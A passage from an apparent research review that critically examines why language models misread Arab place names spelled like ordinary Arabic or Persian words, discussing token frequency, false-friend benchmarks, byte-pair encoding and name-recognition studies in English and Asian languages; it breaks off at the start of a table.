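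Their explanation is that a string with a very high count is often an ordinary word with its own meaning in one of those languages. Personal names could be an exception because people in Iran and Pakistan use many of the same first names. "Hasan" in Persian text is often a man's name too, so the model would learn the right reading from that text.

Naous and Xu show the decline only in a chart, without figures for its size, and their one example is doubtful. They say the name of Ouazzane, a Moroccan town, is also the Persian word for "weight". But the town is usually spelled وزان in Arabic, while "weight" is usually spelled وزن in Persian, without the letter for long *a*, so the strings differ. Persian also borrowed the word from Arabic, where it has the same spelling and meaning, so even an exact match would have been a collision within Arabic too.

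The last four letters of the Persian plural اوزان ("weights") spell Ouazzane, the town's name. If the search program ignored word boundaries, it would have counted every use of this plural as a match for the town. That would give Ouazzane a high count in Persian even if no Persian word had the same spelling.

The list of languages is also a little odd because it includes Tajik, a form of Persian that people in Tajikistan write mainly in Cyrillic. Cyrillic text cannot match a name in Arabic letters, and neither can text in the Latin letters that many Kurds use, especially in Turkey. The combined count therefore probably reflects Persian and Urdu far more than Tajik. Even in Persian, some apparent matches are not real, because Persian keyboards normally produce different character codes for *k* and *y* than Arabic keyboards do. A name with one of these letters can look almost the same in both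 languages but be a different string to the tokenizer, unless software has converted the letters first.

A more serious problem is that a string's frequency in Persian may reflect its frequency in Arabic. Persian and Urdu have borrowed many Arabic words, often with their meanings, so an Arab village whose name is a common Arabic adjective will tend to have a high count in Persian too. Since models do badly on strings that are extremely common in Arabic, they would seem to do badly on strings that are common in Persian, even if Persian text had no effect on the models.

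Word frequencies can be correlated even between languages that share fewer borrowed words. *Is Cross-Lingual Transfer in Bilingual Models Human-Like?* (Škrjanec, Winther et al., 2026) compared words spelled the same in Dutch and English. Words that were frequent in one language tended to be frequent in the other, although the correlation was weaker for words whose meanings differed between the two.

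One could separate the two explanations by comparing Arab places whose names are equally frequent in Arabic but differ in frequency in Persian, preferably names with no second meaning in Arabic. Naous and Xu do not report such a comparison. The stable accuracy on personal names is some evidence that the other languages have a real effect. If the Persian count were only a proxy for the Arabic one, accuracy on personal names should have fallen too, as it does for those that are extremely frequent in Arabic. But without figures, readers cannot tell how large the difference between personal names and places was.

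### A model trained only on Arabic

A simple check is to compare multilingual models with ARBERT, the Arabic-only model. ARBERT scores 60.47 F1 on Arab locations and 89.32 on Western ones. This gap of 28.85 points is slightly larger than the gaps Naous and Xu found for the multilingual models XLM-R and XLM-V. The table gives the gaps in Arabic for all three models in F1 points, where a positive number again means a better score on Western entities.

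| Entity type | ARBERT (Arabic only) | XLM-R (multilingual) | XLM-V (multilingual) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 28.9 | 27.3 | 24.7 |
| Female first names | 6.2 | 20.4 | 27.2 |
| Male first names | 1.0 | 4.9 | 10.2 |
| Dishes | 12.2 | 9.8 | 12.0 |
| Drinks | 11.7 | 9.8 | 11.7 |
| Football clubs | 3.9 | 9.6 | 8.3 |
| Places of worship | 9.6 | 1.8 | 13.0 |
| Authors | −2.2 | 1.1 | 1.9 |

Persian and Urdu are not necessary for a large location gap. They could still add to the gap in multilingual models, but then some other weakness in ARBERT must add about as much to its gap.

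ARBERT has much smaller gaps than the multilingual models on first names, but its gaps for locations and dishes are no smaller. The frequency result is evidence against crediting the difference in names to the absence of other languages, because Persian and Urdu seemed to interfere least with names, while locations and foods were among the entities most affected. The three models also differ in their training text and vocabulary size, so the table cannot show what caused the difference in names.

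### Tests with false friends

Words that look alike in two languages but differ in meaning are called *false friends*. Several groups have tested whether language models confuse them, mostly using ordinary words rather than names.

*Thank You, Stingray* (Cahyawijaya, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced StingrayBench, the first benchmark for this, with 705 items in four language pairs. The title comes from *pagi*, which means "morning" in Indonesian and "stingray" in Tagalog. Native speakers wrote a sentence with such a word in one language, translated it into the other, and put the false friend where the correct translation belonged. With *pagi*, this produced a Tagalog sentence that means roughly "Today's stingray, I feel happy". Models had to choose the more sensible of the two sentences, or classify the word's use in one of them as correct or incorrect.

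Many models did well on true cognates, which look alike and share a meaning, and several scored above 90%. Most models scored close to random guessing on false friends. The models were from 2024 or earlier, such as Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o mini, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones.

The differences between language pairs may matter more here. Models had more trouble telling Indonesian from Malay than Indonesian from Tagalog, even though training data typically contains less Tagalog than Malay. Larger models did no better on the Indonesian-Malay pair. Cahyawijaya and colleagues suspect that the two languages are too similar for the surrounding words to help much. If so, Arabic and Persian should be one of the easier pairs, because although they share a script and many words, they belong to different language families and have very different grammars.

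Tanwar, Oke and Chakraborty (2025), in *Multilingual LLMs Struggle to Link Orthography and Semantics in Bilingual Word Processing*, tested five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on English paired with Spanish, French and German, using 420 word pairs for each combination. The models had to say whether the two words in a pair, such as the English "gift" and the German *Gift* ("poison"), had the same meaning.

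Llama 3.1 was right about 94% of cognates but only 29% of false friends, where guessing would have given 50%. On false friends with identical spelling, it scored between 0% and 6%, depending on the language. Of the five models, only BLOOMZ did well on false friends, scoring 90%, but it answered "different" for nearly every pair and got only 22% of cognates right.

The models may have failed this task even though they had learned the meanings. In a second task, Tanwar and colleagues gave the models a single word, named its language and offered two definitions. Llama 3.1 did almost equally well on Spanish false friends (72%) and Spanish cognates (74%). So the first task may have been hard mainly because two identical words give a model little information beyond their spelling.

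Tanwar and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 in a setting closer to extraction, where the model has a whole text to go on. They replaced a word in a sentence with its look-alike from the other language. In English sentences, the model recovered the meaning that fitted the sentence in about 70% of cases, but in Spanish, French and German sentences it did so in only 34%. These percentages are not quite accuracy scores, because a reader might reasonably not want a model to repair such sentences. Still, the model seems to have made less use of context outside English. If the same is true in Arabic, even a collision that is easy to resolve from context could cause mistakes.

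Liang, Abo Mokh and Alhafni (2026), in *When Similar Means Different*, tested newer models on Arabic and Hebrew, two related languages. Their benchmark has 858 true cognates, 364 false friends and 636 loanwords. One false friend is the Arabic *laḥm*, "meat", which corresponds to the Hebrew *leḥem*, "bread". When asked to classify each pair without context, GPT-5.4 was correct for 85.9% of true cognates and 47.0% of false friends. The gap was much wider for DeepSeek-v4-pro, at 91.6% and 1.1%. GPT-4o did better on false friends (71.4%) than on true cognates (62.5%).

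The low scores on false friends are partly due to the unclear boundary between false friends and cognates. A second expert checked 149 of the cognates and false friends and disagreed with the first annotator on 15% of them, nearly always about which of the two categories was right. Adding example sentences as context raised overall accuracy by 10 points for GPT-5.4 and 15 points for GPT-4o.

Arabic and Hebrew have different alphabets, so *laḥm* and *leḥem* have no letters in common for a tokenizer to match. The models must have learned which letters and sounds correspond, and then relied on the resemblance. A word in one language can therefore affect how a model reads a word in another even when the two share no tokens. However, Liang and colleagues told the annotators to reject names of people and places, so the benchmark cannot show whether this happens with them.

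They also compared four ways of writing the words: plain spelling, spelling with vowel marks, phonetic symbols and Latin letters. Plain spelling was generally best, even though the lack of vowel marks makes many Arabic words ambiguous. When GPT-5.4 classified pairs, vowel marks lowered its accuracy by 1.8 points, phonetic symbols by 11.3 and Latin letters by 20.1.

The effect was much larger when the model had to decide whether the Arabic sentence, the Hebrew sentence or both used a word correctly. GPT-5.4 scored 79.0% with plain spelling, but adding vowel marks lowered its score by 45.9 points, to about chance. This is probably because the training data contains little Arabic or Hebrew with vowel marks. Some marks may also have been wrong, since software added them. Either way, adding vowel marks to an Arabic text is not an obvious remedy for ambiguous names.

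### The effect of sharing tokens

All these tests used finished models, so they cannot show what would have happened if the two languages had not shared any tokens. Kallini, Jurafsky and colleagues (2025), in *False Friends Are Not Foes*, trained 24 small models to find out. Each model learned English and one other language: Spanish, German, Turkish, Chinese, Arabic or Swahili. For every pair, the team trained four versions on the same text, which the tokenizer split in the same way each time. The versions differed only in which tokens had the same number in both languages:

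- all the tokens that occur in both languages,
- only the half with the most similar meanings,
- only the half with the least similar meanings,
- none.

To measure similarity, the team took 100 occurrences of a token in each language, used XLM-R to turn them into vectors, and compared the averages. They then trained the models further on two tasks in English and tested them in the other language. One task was answering questions about a text. The other was deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. These are the results in Arabic:

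| Shared tokens | Sentence pairs (accuracy) | Question answering (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 61.32 | 29.58 |
| Most similar half | 61.14 | 28.96 |
| Least similar half | 49.40 | 9.46 |
| None | 32.93 | 6.14 |

When the languages shared no tokens, the model did no better than chance on sentence pairs. Sharing even the tokens with the least similar meanings helped, and adding them to the tokens with similar meanings did no visible harm. The models' English scores hardly depended on which tokens the languages shared. Kallini and colleagues conclude that developers should not try to reduce overlap between languages.

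This is good evidence against a general fear of false friends, but it has limited bearing on Arab place names. The models had to apply in Arabic what they had learned in English, and shared tokens matter a great deal for that because they connect the two languages. Many of the English-Arabic tokens with similar meanings were English words that Arabic writers used in their texts. The experiment did not pair Arabic with Persian, where the shared tokens would be words in Arabic script.

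Another of its findings suggests how sharing tokens could cause harm. In the four less closely related pairs, including English and Arabic, when the two languages shared only the tokens least similar in meaning, the model represented those tokens as more alike across the languages than tokens with similar meanings. Sharing could likewise bring the name of an Arab town closer to an unrelated Persian noun.

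Škrjanec and colleagues ran a similar experiment with individual words. They trained small models on about 300 million tokens of Dutch and 100 million of English. They varied whether the two languages shared one representation or had separate ones for 2,806 words with the same meaning and 511 false friends, such as *brand*, which means "fire" in Dutch. They then measured how well the models predicted such words in sentences, compared with words that exist in only one of the languages. In "De beelden van de brand" ("the images of the fire"), for instance, the comparison word was *kogel* ("bullet").

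False friends with a shared representation were easier to predict than the comparison words. Much of the advantage seems to have come from frequency, since the shared word appeared in the training data for both languages. After the team accounted for the frequencies in Dutch and English, the remaining difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.06), though the test had only 32 pairs of sentences.

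This appears to conflict with the text-infilling result of Naous and Xu, in which Arab entities became less probable relative to Western ones as their strings became more frequent in other languages. However, the Dutch sentences gave few clues about the next word, so a frequent word was a good guess. The Arabic sentences called for a town or a dish, and a string that appeared in the training data mostly as an ordinary word would tend to get a low probability there. Predicting a string is also easier than recognising what it refers to, so a model could assign *brand* a high probability in a Dutch sentence and still represent its meaning poorly.

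The Dutch-English experiment cannot show how sharing names affects a model, because Škrjanec and colleagues let the two languages share names in every version. They reasoned that a name usually refers to the same thing in any language. This is true of Beirut, so what a model learns about the city from Persian text can improve its Arabic. This is one reason sharing tokens helps on average. Kallini and colleagues cite earlier work by Limisiewicz and others (2023) in which overlap improved named entity recognition but could lower performance on grammatical tasks.

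Sharing tokens can raise average accuracy while badly hurting accuracy on a few names. Suppose it raises accuracy by 10 points on 98 out of 100 entities and lowers it by 20 points on the other two, whose names are common words in Persian. Average accuracy still rises by 9.4 points, so a developer who looked only at the average would miss the losses. Western names in Arabic letters probably match few ordinary Persian words, so the losses would fall mostly on Arab entities. Sharing could then raise a model's accuracy on both Arab and Western entities and still widen the gap between them.

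## How tokenizers encode an ambiguous name

Naous and Xu suggest that tokenizers make word-sense collisions harder to resolve. A common word usually has its own token, and a town spelled the same way shares that token. The models they tested did worst on place names that were a single token, but this does not prove that the tokenizer was the cause.

### How a common word becomes one token

Many tokenizers learn their vocabulary by byte-pair encoding (described in *Parity-Aware Byte-Pair Encoding*, Foroutan, Meister and colleagues, 2025). The procedure starts with single bytes, counts how often each pair of neighbouring tokens occurs in a large body of text, and merges the most frequent pair into a new token. It repeats the counting and merging until the vocabulary reaches a size the developers chose in advance. To encode new text, the tokenizer applies the same merges in the same order.

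Suppose the text consists of only 25 words. Latin letters stand in for Arabic ones here, and the procedure starts from letters instead of bytes:

- *jdyda*, "new" (feminine), 10 times
- *jdyd*, "new" (masculine), 6 times
- *yd*, "hand", 5 times
- *jd*, "grandfather", 3 times
- *dnfr*, "Denver", once

The first four merges are:

| Merge | Occurrences of the pair | "New" (feminine) | "Denver" |
|---|---|---|---|
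| Start | – | j · d · y · d · a | d · n · f · r |
| y + d | 21 | j · d · yd · a | d · n · f · r |
| j + d | 19 | jd · yd · a | d · n · f · r |
| jd + yd | 16 | jdyd · a | d · n · f · r |
| jdyd + a | 10 | jdyda | d · n · f · r |

"New" is now one token and Denver is still four. (Denver is common enough in real Arabic text that some of its letters would merge too, but a small foreign town might stay in pieces.)

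The village of Djedida is also spelled *jdyda*. If one of the ten occurrences had referred to the village, the merges would have been the same, because the procedure uses only letter counts. The model represents each token by a vector, a list of numbers that training adjusts whenever the token appears. Since *jdyda* nearly always means "new", the vector for the village's name mostly reflects the adjective, and later layers have to correct this. Denver's four pieces mean little individually, but the sequence has only one meaning.

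An ambiguous name is still ambiguous after it is split into several tokens. The Saudi city of Jeddah is spelled like the Arabic for "grandmother", *jda*, and the merges above turn both into *jd* and *a*. Any tokenizer that works from spelling alone gives both senses the same tokens. Naous and Xu attribute the trouble with one-token names to the model receiving the name and the ordinary word in the same form, but this is equally true of an ambiguous name with several tokens.

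A single token could still be worse because its vector already reflects the word's ordinary meaning before the model has processed any context. When the tokenizer splits a word into pieces, the model has to build the word's meaning in later layers, where the rest of the sentence can influence the result. This is plausible, but Naous and Xu did not test it.

### Accuracy by number of tokens

Naous and Xu grouped the names of Arab locations by how many tokens each model's tokenizer split them into. Llama 3.3, ARBERT and Jais (a 13-billion-parameter model for Arabic and English) all did worst on one-token names, especially ambiguous ones. Accuracy rose with the number of tokens, and the difference in accuracy between names with and without an ambiguous token gradually shrank. The pattern was clearest for ARBERT, an Arabic-only model with a vocabulary of about 93,000 tokens.

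Byte-pair encoding gives single tokens to the most frequent strings, which among Arab place names are often ordinary words. The result for one-token names may therefore largely repeat the earlier result about frequency. Djedida could be just as hard for a model if its tokenizer split it in two.

The shrinking difference is also weaker evidence than it seems, because Naous and Xu checked for ambiguity token by token. A one-token name counted as ambiguous if it matched an Arabic word with several uses, and a name split into several tokens counted if any one of them matched such a word. By the same rule, an English tokenizer that split "Manchester" into "Man" and "chester" would make the name ambiguous, even though the full name isn't confused with the word "man". Such names would probably cause little trouble anyway, so their high accuracy doesn't show that splitting a truly ambiguous name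 would help.

Models also did worse on one-token names than on longer ones even when the check found no second meaning, which does not fit an explanation based on ambiguity alone. In the dictionary test, by contrast, they had extracted close to 90% of the frequent, unambiguous places. The check may have missed some ordinary uses, such as inflected forms that a dictionary doesn't list separately. Encoding a name as a single token may also make it harder for models, or the one-token names may be harder in some other way.

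English first names present a similar problem. An and Rudinger (2023) found in *Nichelle and Nancy* that White names and men's names in the United States were more likely than others to be a single token. If a model treated "Nichelle" and "Nancy" differently, the cause could be race or the number of tokens. They therefore selected up to 30 names for each combination of race or ethnicity, gender and number of tokens, 686 in all, and put them into multiple-choice questions about social situations. For each name, they recorded which words in the wrong answers tended to mislead BERT, an older English model.

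The errors differed between Black and White women's names even when all the names were single tokens, and they differed with the number of tokens within one demographic group. An and Rudinger concluded that developers would have to address both causes. Their study shows how to separate the effects of two factors that usually occur together, though it did not involve names that are also ordinary words.

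Doing the same with Arab place names in a single model would be difficult because it would require ambiguous names that are equally frequent but differ in their number of tokens. A name's frequency largely determines how many tokens it has.

### Vocabulary size

Naous and Xu also compared models by the number of Arabic tokens in their vocabularies. On one-token names, models with medium-sized Arabic vocabularies did best, and accuracy was much lower for models with very large ones. Naous and Xu attribute the drop to larger vocabularies encoding more of the frequent words as single tokens, so that more names share a token with an ordinary word.

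This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the vocabulary, because the models also differed in size, task, training data, languages and age. Models with the same tokenizer can also differ a great deal in accuracy. For instance, the five Qwen 2.5 models share a tokenizer, but the larger ones did better in the dictionary test.

The set of one-token names also changes with the vocabulary. A tokenizer with more Arabic tokens keeps rarer strings whole, so the models were not tested on the same names. This also makes the explanation less convincing, because the worst collisions involve words as common as "new", which would probably already be single tokens in a medium-sized vocabulary. Enlarging the vocabulary further would mostly add less common words, and there is no obvious reason why these should be the hardest.

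XLM-R and XLM-V make a slightly better comparison because both were trained on the same kind of multilingual web text. XLM-V's vocabulary has about a million tokens across all its languages, roughly four times as many as XLM-R's. Yet XLM-V scored almost the same as XLM-R on Arab locations (64.55 F1), even though Naous and Xu used a smaller version of XLM-V. XLM-V did much worse on Arab women's names (48.48 against 62.22), but it also did worse on Western ones (75.68 against 82.65), so its smaller size may be the reason. These scores include names split into any number of tokens, but they provide little evidence that a large vocabulary is a major cause of the location gap.

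### Testing the tokenizer separately

One way to separate the tokenizer's effect from that of word frequency is to compare words near the vocabulary cutoff. Byte-pair encoding adds tokens one at a time, and developers choose more or less arbitrarily when to stop. Words on either side of the cutoff are similar, but only those before it have their own token. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025) used this comparison in *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* to estimate the effect of representing a word as a single token.

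Lesci and colleagues found that, in an English model with 57 million parameters and a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, having its own token made a word around 17 times as probable. The effect was smaller in a model with 850 million parameters, at about 2.7 times, but it did not fade as training continued. They measured the probability a model assigns to a word, which matters for text infilling. Their result does not show whether a model recognises a name already in the text.

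The same method would work for extraction if enough Arab place names lay close to a cutoff. But it would reveal little about names like Djedida, because "new" is so common that it lies far from the cutoff of any ordinary vocabulary. Researchers would also need to know which tokens would have come next after the cutoff, and developers rarely publish this.

A more direct test would be to train the same model several times with different tokenizers and compare its accuracy on ambiguous and unambiguous names. If encoding a name as a single token causes the errors, the difference in accuracy should grow as more names become single tokens.

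AlOtaibi, Alyahya and colleagues (2025), in *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes*, trained models that would suit such a test. Each has about one billion parameters, and their tokenizers have vocabularies of 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000 tokens. The largest vocabulary reduced the average Arabic word from 1.37 tokens to 1.10. At 1.10, at least 90% of the words in a text must be single tokens, compared with at least 63% at 1.37. If single tokens are harmful, the model with the largest vocabulary should have the most trouble with ambiguous names.

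AlOtaibi and colleagues tested the models on four Arabic benchmarks of multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, and accuracy did not consistently rise with vocabulary size. None of the benchmarks measured whether a model could find an ambiguous name in a text, so the study provides evidence about text length and general accuracy but not about ambiguity.

Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025), in *TokSuite*, trained 14 models with the same architecture, starting values and collection of training text, but gave each a different existing tokenizer. The vocabularies ranged from 259 tokens to more than 256,000. Each model processed about 100 billion tokens, so those whose tokenizers packed more text into each token were trained on more text. Altıntaş and colleagues checked four models trained on equal amounts of text and found that the differences in the amount of text did not explain the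 differences in robustness.

One benchmark tests whether models still answer easy questions correctly when the wording contains typing errors, optional vowel marks or other changes. The most robust model on average used a tokenizer with only 32,000 tokens, all learned from English. This surprising result concerns altered text and doesn't bear directly on words with two meanings.

The models could still be useful, however, because they were trained on Persian, which uses the same script as Arabic, has no capital letters and usually leaves short vowels unwritten. Someone could fine-tune them for NER and test them on Persian places whose names are also ordinary words. One of the models processes text byte by byte, so it never encodes a Persian word as a single token. If single tokens were the main problem, the difference in NER performance between ambiguous and unambiguous names should be much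 smaller for that model than for the others.

Researchers can also force a name into a different split while keeping the spelling, the sentence and the model the same. For instance, *Jdyda* could enter as *jd*, *yd* and *a* even if the tokenizer would normally keep it whole. The difficulty is that the word hardly ever appeared in this form during the model's training.

In English, models cope surprisingly well when text is split into tokens in unusual ways. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and Ahia, 2025) found that instruction-trained models kept up to 93.4% of their performance when the text was split at random, and 90.8% when it was split into single characters. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) repeated the experiment in 27 languages and found that this robustness did not carry over to all of them. Random splits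 lowered performance by an average of 10% to 24%, depending on the model. On a task that required extracting an answer from a text, the average loss was 12% to 24%.

Some of this loss could come from the longer token sequences that random splits usually produce. Ghosh and Jyothi therefore repeated a multiple-choice science test with splits that produced at most 5% more tokens than normal. Accuracy in Arabic still fell from 78.3% to 73.0%, so the unfamiliar splits themselves do some harm in that language. Accuracy in English barely changed, from 88.0% to 87.9%.

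Those experiments changed the splits of the whole prompt, so their results do not show what happens when only the split of a name changes. A test of ambiguity would have to change only that split, for both ambiguous and unambiguous place names. If this lowered accuracy on unambiguous names from 90% to 85%, the unfamiliar split would seem to reduce accuracy by 5 points, and ambiguous names that started at 70% would be expected to fall to 65%. If they rose to 72% instead, 7 points better than expected, that would be good evidence that encoding the name as a single token had been part of the problem.

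Zheng and colleagues found that models treat unusual splits as if the text contained misspellings. A model might more easily mistake a common adjective for a name if it looks misspelled, which would raise accuracy on ambiguous places without improving the model's grasp of context. The test should therefore include sentences in which the same string is an ordinary word, such as "The issue is proposed for discussion", to check whether the model starts labeling ordinary words as places.

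### Changing the tokenizer as a remedy

Naous and Xu call for better tokenizers that can handle these names. The simplest change would be a smaller Arabic vocabulary, but this would split more words into pieces, so Arabic text would take more tokens and more computation to process. *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* (2026) gives the example of an Arabic word meaning "and they will recognize it", which GPT-2's English-trained tokenizer splits into eleven tokens, mostly individual characters. Llama 3.1's tokenizer uses far fewer. Younes also cites earlier studies in which splits that did not match the structure of Arabic words lowered accuracy. A change that helped with Djedida could therefore make the model worse at reading the rest of the sentence.

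Some developers try to make the splits follow Arabic word structure instead. *Morphemes Without Borders* (2026) compares the tokenizers of seven models, including GPT-4o, Llama 3 and the Arabic-centred Fanar and ALLaM. Only Fanar's developers explicitly used information about meaningful word parts. A tokenizer built this way might split off the feminine ending of *matrooha*, which could help a model relate the word to other forms of "proposed". But it would also split the place name, where the ending gives no information about the place.

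Foroutan and colleagues propose parity-aware byte-pair encoding to address a different kind of unfairness. Ordinary byte-pair encoding favours languages that are common in the training text, so the same content can take many more tokens in other languages and cost more for users who pay by the token. At each step, the new method merges the most frequent pair in the language whose text is currently the least compressed. This reduced a measure of inequality in token counts across 30 languages from 0.064 to 0.007, where zero means that every language needs the same number of tokens for the same content.

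To check for side effects, Foroutan and colleagues trained 3-billion-parameter models and tested them on up to twelve benchmarks per language. The average score in Arabic was 39.0% with a version of the method that uses ordinary merges for the first half of the vocabulary, compared with 38.2% for ordinary byte-pair encoding. The standard errors were about 2.9 points, so the scores are effectively equal. The benchmarks did not test ambiguous names.

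The method could even make collisions worse, because it still merges the most frequent pairs within a language without regard to meaning. If Arabic was poorly compressed before, it would gain merges, and more of its common words would become single tokens. By Naous and Xu's account, that should make names spelled like those words harder to recognise, even though Arabic speakers would pay less for the same text.

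Another option is to keep the tokenizer but train the model on several splits of the same text, so that it relies less on any one of them. Ghosh and Jyothi tried this with Qwen3-8B and a small set of English science questions. With 30 copies of each question in varied splits, average accuracy across languages rose from 78.3% to 81.8% on normally split text and from 71.8% to 74.8% on randomly split text. But 30 copies with the normal split had nearly the same effect (81.2% and 73.7%), so most of the gain came from the extra training. The relative loss from random splits stayed at about 8.6%.

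A tokenizer could give the village and the adjective different tokens only if it used the surrounding words. It would then have to classify *jdyda* as a place name or an adjective before the language model had processed the sentence, and any mistake would be difficult for the model to correct.

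## Ambiguous names in English and in Asian languages

English writers capitalise names, which prevents many of the ambiguities that cause trouble in Arabic. Capital letters do not help when both meanings are names, as with Charlotte, a common woman's name and the largest city in North Carolina.

### First names with a second meaning

Mehrabi, Gowda and colleagues (2019), in *Man is to Person as Woman is to Location*, tested five NER programs of the time on US baby names from 1880 to 2018. They put each name into short sentences such as "Charlotte is a person" and counted how often each program failed to label the name as a person. When they weighted each name by the number of babies who received it, every program made more errors on girls' names than on boys'.

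For 2018, the most common girls' names that the program Flair got wrong were Charlotte, Sofia, Victoria, Madison and Aurora, all of which it labelled as locations. Among boys' names, it labelled Jordan and Kaiden as locations, put Christian and Roman in a miscellaneous category and gave King no label. The errors on girls' names affected more people. Parents named 12,940 girls Charlotte that year, about twice as many as boys named Christian.

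All five girls' names are also names of cities, which probably explains these errors. This ambiguity may not explain the whole gap between girls' and boys' names. Girls' names made up 62% of the distinct names in the census data but only 42% of those in two standard collections of training text. A program trained on many mentions of Charlotte the city and few of women called Charlotte would have had both an ambiguous name and too few examples of it as a person's name. Mehrabi and colleagues did not separate these two effects.

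*In the Name of Fairness* (Xiao, Pollard and colleagues, 2023) tested nine tools that find people's names in hospital records so that hospitals can remove them. The names that the tools missed most often usually had another meaning in English, such as Cleveland and An, a woman's first name that looks like the article. Most of the tools also found names from some racial groups more reliably than names from others.

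Xiao and colleagues then compared White, Black and Asian first names that all had a second meaning, such as Faith, Prince and Young. If second meanings had caused the differences between the groups, this comparison should have largely removed them. But the groups stayed in roughly the same order in eight of the nine tools. Xiao and colleagues concluded that second meanings explain why the tools miss certain names, but not necessarily why they miss more names in some groups.

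The test used only about five names per group, and the names were not equally ambiguous. The Asian names included Long, Young and Can, which are much more common as ordinary words than Quincy (one of the Black names) or Faith (one of the White names). These differences could therefore have kept the groups in the same order. The dictionary test of Arab place names has the same weakness.

More varied training data improved recall. Xiao and colleagues trained two of the tools further on clinical notes filled with names from all the groups, then tested them on other names. After this training, spaCy found 95% of names, up from 62%, but the differences between racial groups barely changed. With NeuroNER, those differences shrank by more than half.

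Recent language models rarely mistake names like Charlotte for places. *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (Pham, Kairouz and colleagues, 2026) included Charlotte, Madison, Victoria and Jordan in a list of 200 common American first names. GPT-5-mini labelled names from this list as locations in only 0.22% of tests. If it had done so every time for just those four names, the figure would have been 2%. Models can also use context to distinguish places that share a name. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama 2 clearly distinguished Georgia the country from Georgia the US state by its eighth layer.

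### Names one letter away from something else

The common names served as a baseline for AmBench, a benchmark of about 12,000 rarer names that Pham and colleagues built to test how well language models protect privacy. A company might use a model to remove people's names from a document, and the model can remove only the names it recognises.

Pham and colleagues searched lists of real people's names for those that differ by one letter from the name of a place, organisation, syndrome, mineral or bacterium. Examples are Canad, Versache and Adomite (the mineral is adamite). They then removed every name that exactly matched a non-human entity in Wikidata. AmBench therefore tests near matches instead of word-sense collisions.

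Pham and colleagues put each name in five two-sentence texts that could be about a person or about the thing the name resembles. In one, the speaker is working with Versache on an exciting project, and "the manager" always has fresh ideas. The manager could be Versache or someone at a company of that name. They asked 12 language models to list the personal information in each text, including names.

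GPT-5 recognised 72% of the AmBench names as people's names, compared with 97% of the common names. GPT-5-mini recognised 86% of the AmBench names and almost 100% of the common ones. The table gives the percentages by type, along with the results of a survey of 204 people.

| Name resembles | Number of names | GPT-5 | GPT-5-mini | Survey respondents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 2,061 | 87 | 98 | 87 |
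| Organisation | 3,605 | 59 | 65 | 53 |
| Syndrome | 5,245 | 82 | 97 | 79 |
| Mineral | 589 | 12 | 58 | 33 |
| Bacterium | 677 | 71 | 93 | 77 |
| Plain average of the five types | – | 62 | 82 | 66 |

The plain average is fairer for comparing the models with people, because the models' overall figures give more weight to types with many names. By that measure, respondents did slightly better than GPT-5 and much worse than GPT-5-mini. However, the respondents were given harder names, because Pham and colleagues chose ones that models often got wrong.

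The survey suggests that many of the texts are ambiguous. Respondents identified 97% of common names, such as Alice, as people, but they also mistook 40% of well-known places, companies and other non-human entities for people. The figure was 71% for places, which the texts refer to as "she". Pham and colleagues reply that untrained respondents are not the right standard for privacy, and that people would at least notice the name in such a short text, whereas models often left it out of their answers.

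A model may omit a name because it misclassified the word rather than because it missed it. The prompt listed the kinds of personal information to report, and minerals were not among them, so a model that classified Adomite as a mineral would have followed the prompt by leaving it out. GPT-5-mini omitted 38% of the mineral-like names. The prompt did include a category for organisations, and GPT-5-mini put 35% of the organisation-like names in it.

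Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, had the highest overall score, 87%. This is weak evidence of how well it handles ambiguity, because it recognised the same share of common names, and about 4.5% of the names it reported did not match the name in the text.

It is also unclear how much of the gap comes from resemblance. The AmBench names are much rarer than Mary or James, so a model might miss them because they are unfamiliar. A better baseline would include equally rare names that do not resemble anything else. Pham and colleagues also used each type of name only in the matching texts, such as mineral-like names in the mineral texts. If a model labels Versache as an organisation, the cause could be the name's resemblance to Versace, the wording about a manager, or both.

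Pham and colleagues compared recall with the number of Google results for each name. For names resembling organisations or bacteria, recall generally rose with the number of results. For mineral-like names, most models improved up to a point and then did worse on the names with the most results. This curve resembles the one for Arab entities, and the cause may be similar, since a search count also measures how often a string appears.

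Hints in the prompt helped considerably. Pham and colleagues first told three models to consider whether an unusual word might be a name. They then added an example of a woman called Italys and explained that real people have this name.

| Model | No hint | Instruction | Instruction and example |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 86 | 88 | 92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78 | 82 | 95 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 84 | 84 | 87 |

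The example closely resembled the place texts, but it also helped with other types. With it, Gemini 2.5 Flash recognised 83% of the mineral-like names, up from 33%. The model was evidently able to read these words as names but had usually read them another way. The experiment did not test whether the example also led models to label real minerals as people. Every text contained a person's name, so a model that took every unusual word for a person would have scored perfectly.

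Newer models need less help recognising ambiguous names. Pham and colleagues tested Gemini 3.0 Pro and Flash after their paper had been accepted, and the models recognised 92–93% of the AmBench names with no false positives.

Pham and colleagues also tested Clio, Anthropic's system for summarising conversations with Claude. Its developers instruct the model to leave out all names. The summaries in the test came from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from 2024. When users asked for help paraphrasing the benchmark's texts, 7.6% of the summaries still contained the name if it was a common one. The average for the five types of AmBench names was lower, at 3.9%, although it reached 11.3% for mineral-like names. Pham and colleagues attribute the leaks of common names mostly to those that are also the names of places or organisations, such as Austin and Virginia.

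### Native and Western entities in nine languages

Naous and colleagues used Camellia to test whether the lead for Western entities in Arabic also appears in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Vietnamese, Urdu, Hindi, Malayalam, Marathi and Gujarati. For extraction, they collected between 47 and 78 paragraph-long texts per language and filled each one with 50 random native entities (Pakistani ones for Urdu, for example), then with 50 random Western ones. An answer counted only if it matched the entity exactly.

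The caption of their gap table does not make clear which accuracy they subtracted from which, but the separate scores do. In Japanese, Llama 3.3 extracted 91.49% of Japanese entities and 83.94% of Western ones, and the table lists the gap as 7.55. Positive numbers therefore favour native entities, the opposite of the Arabic tables above. These are the gaps in percentage points:

| Language | Llama 3.3 | Qwen 2.5 | Aya Expanse | Gemma 3 |
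|---|---|---|---|---|
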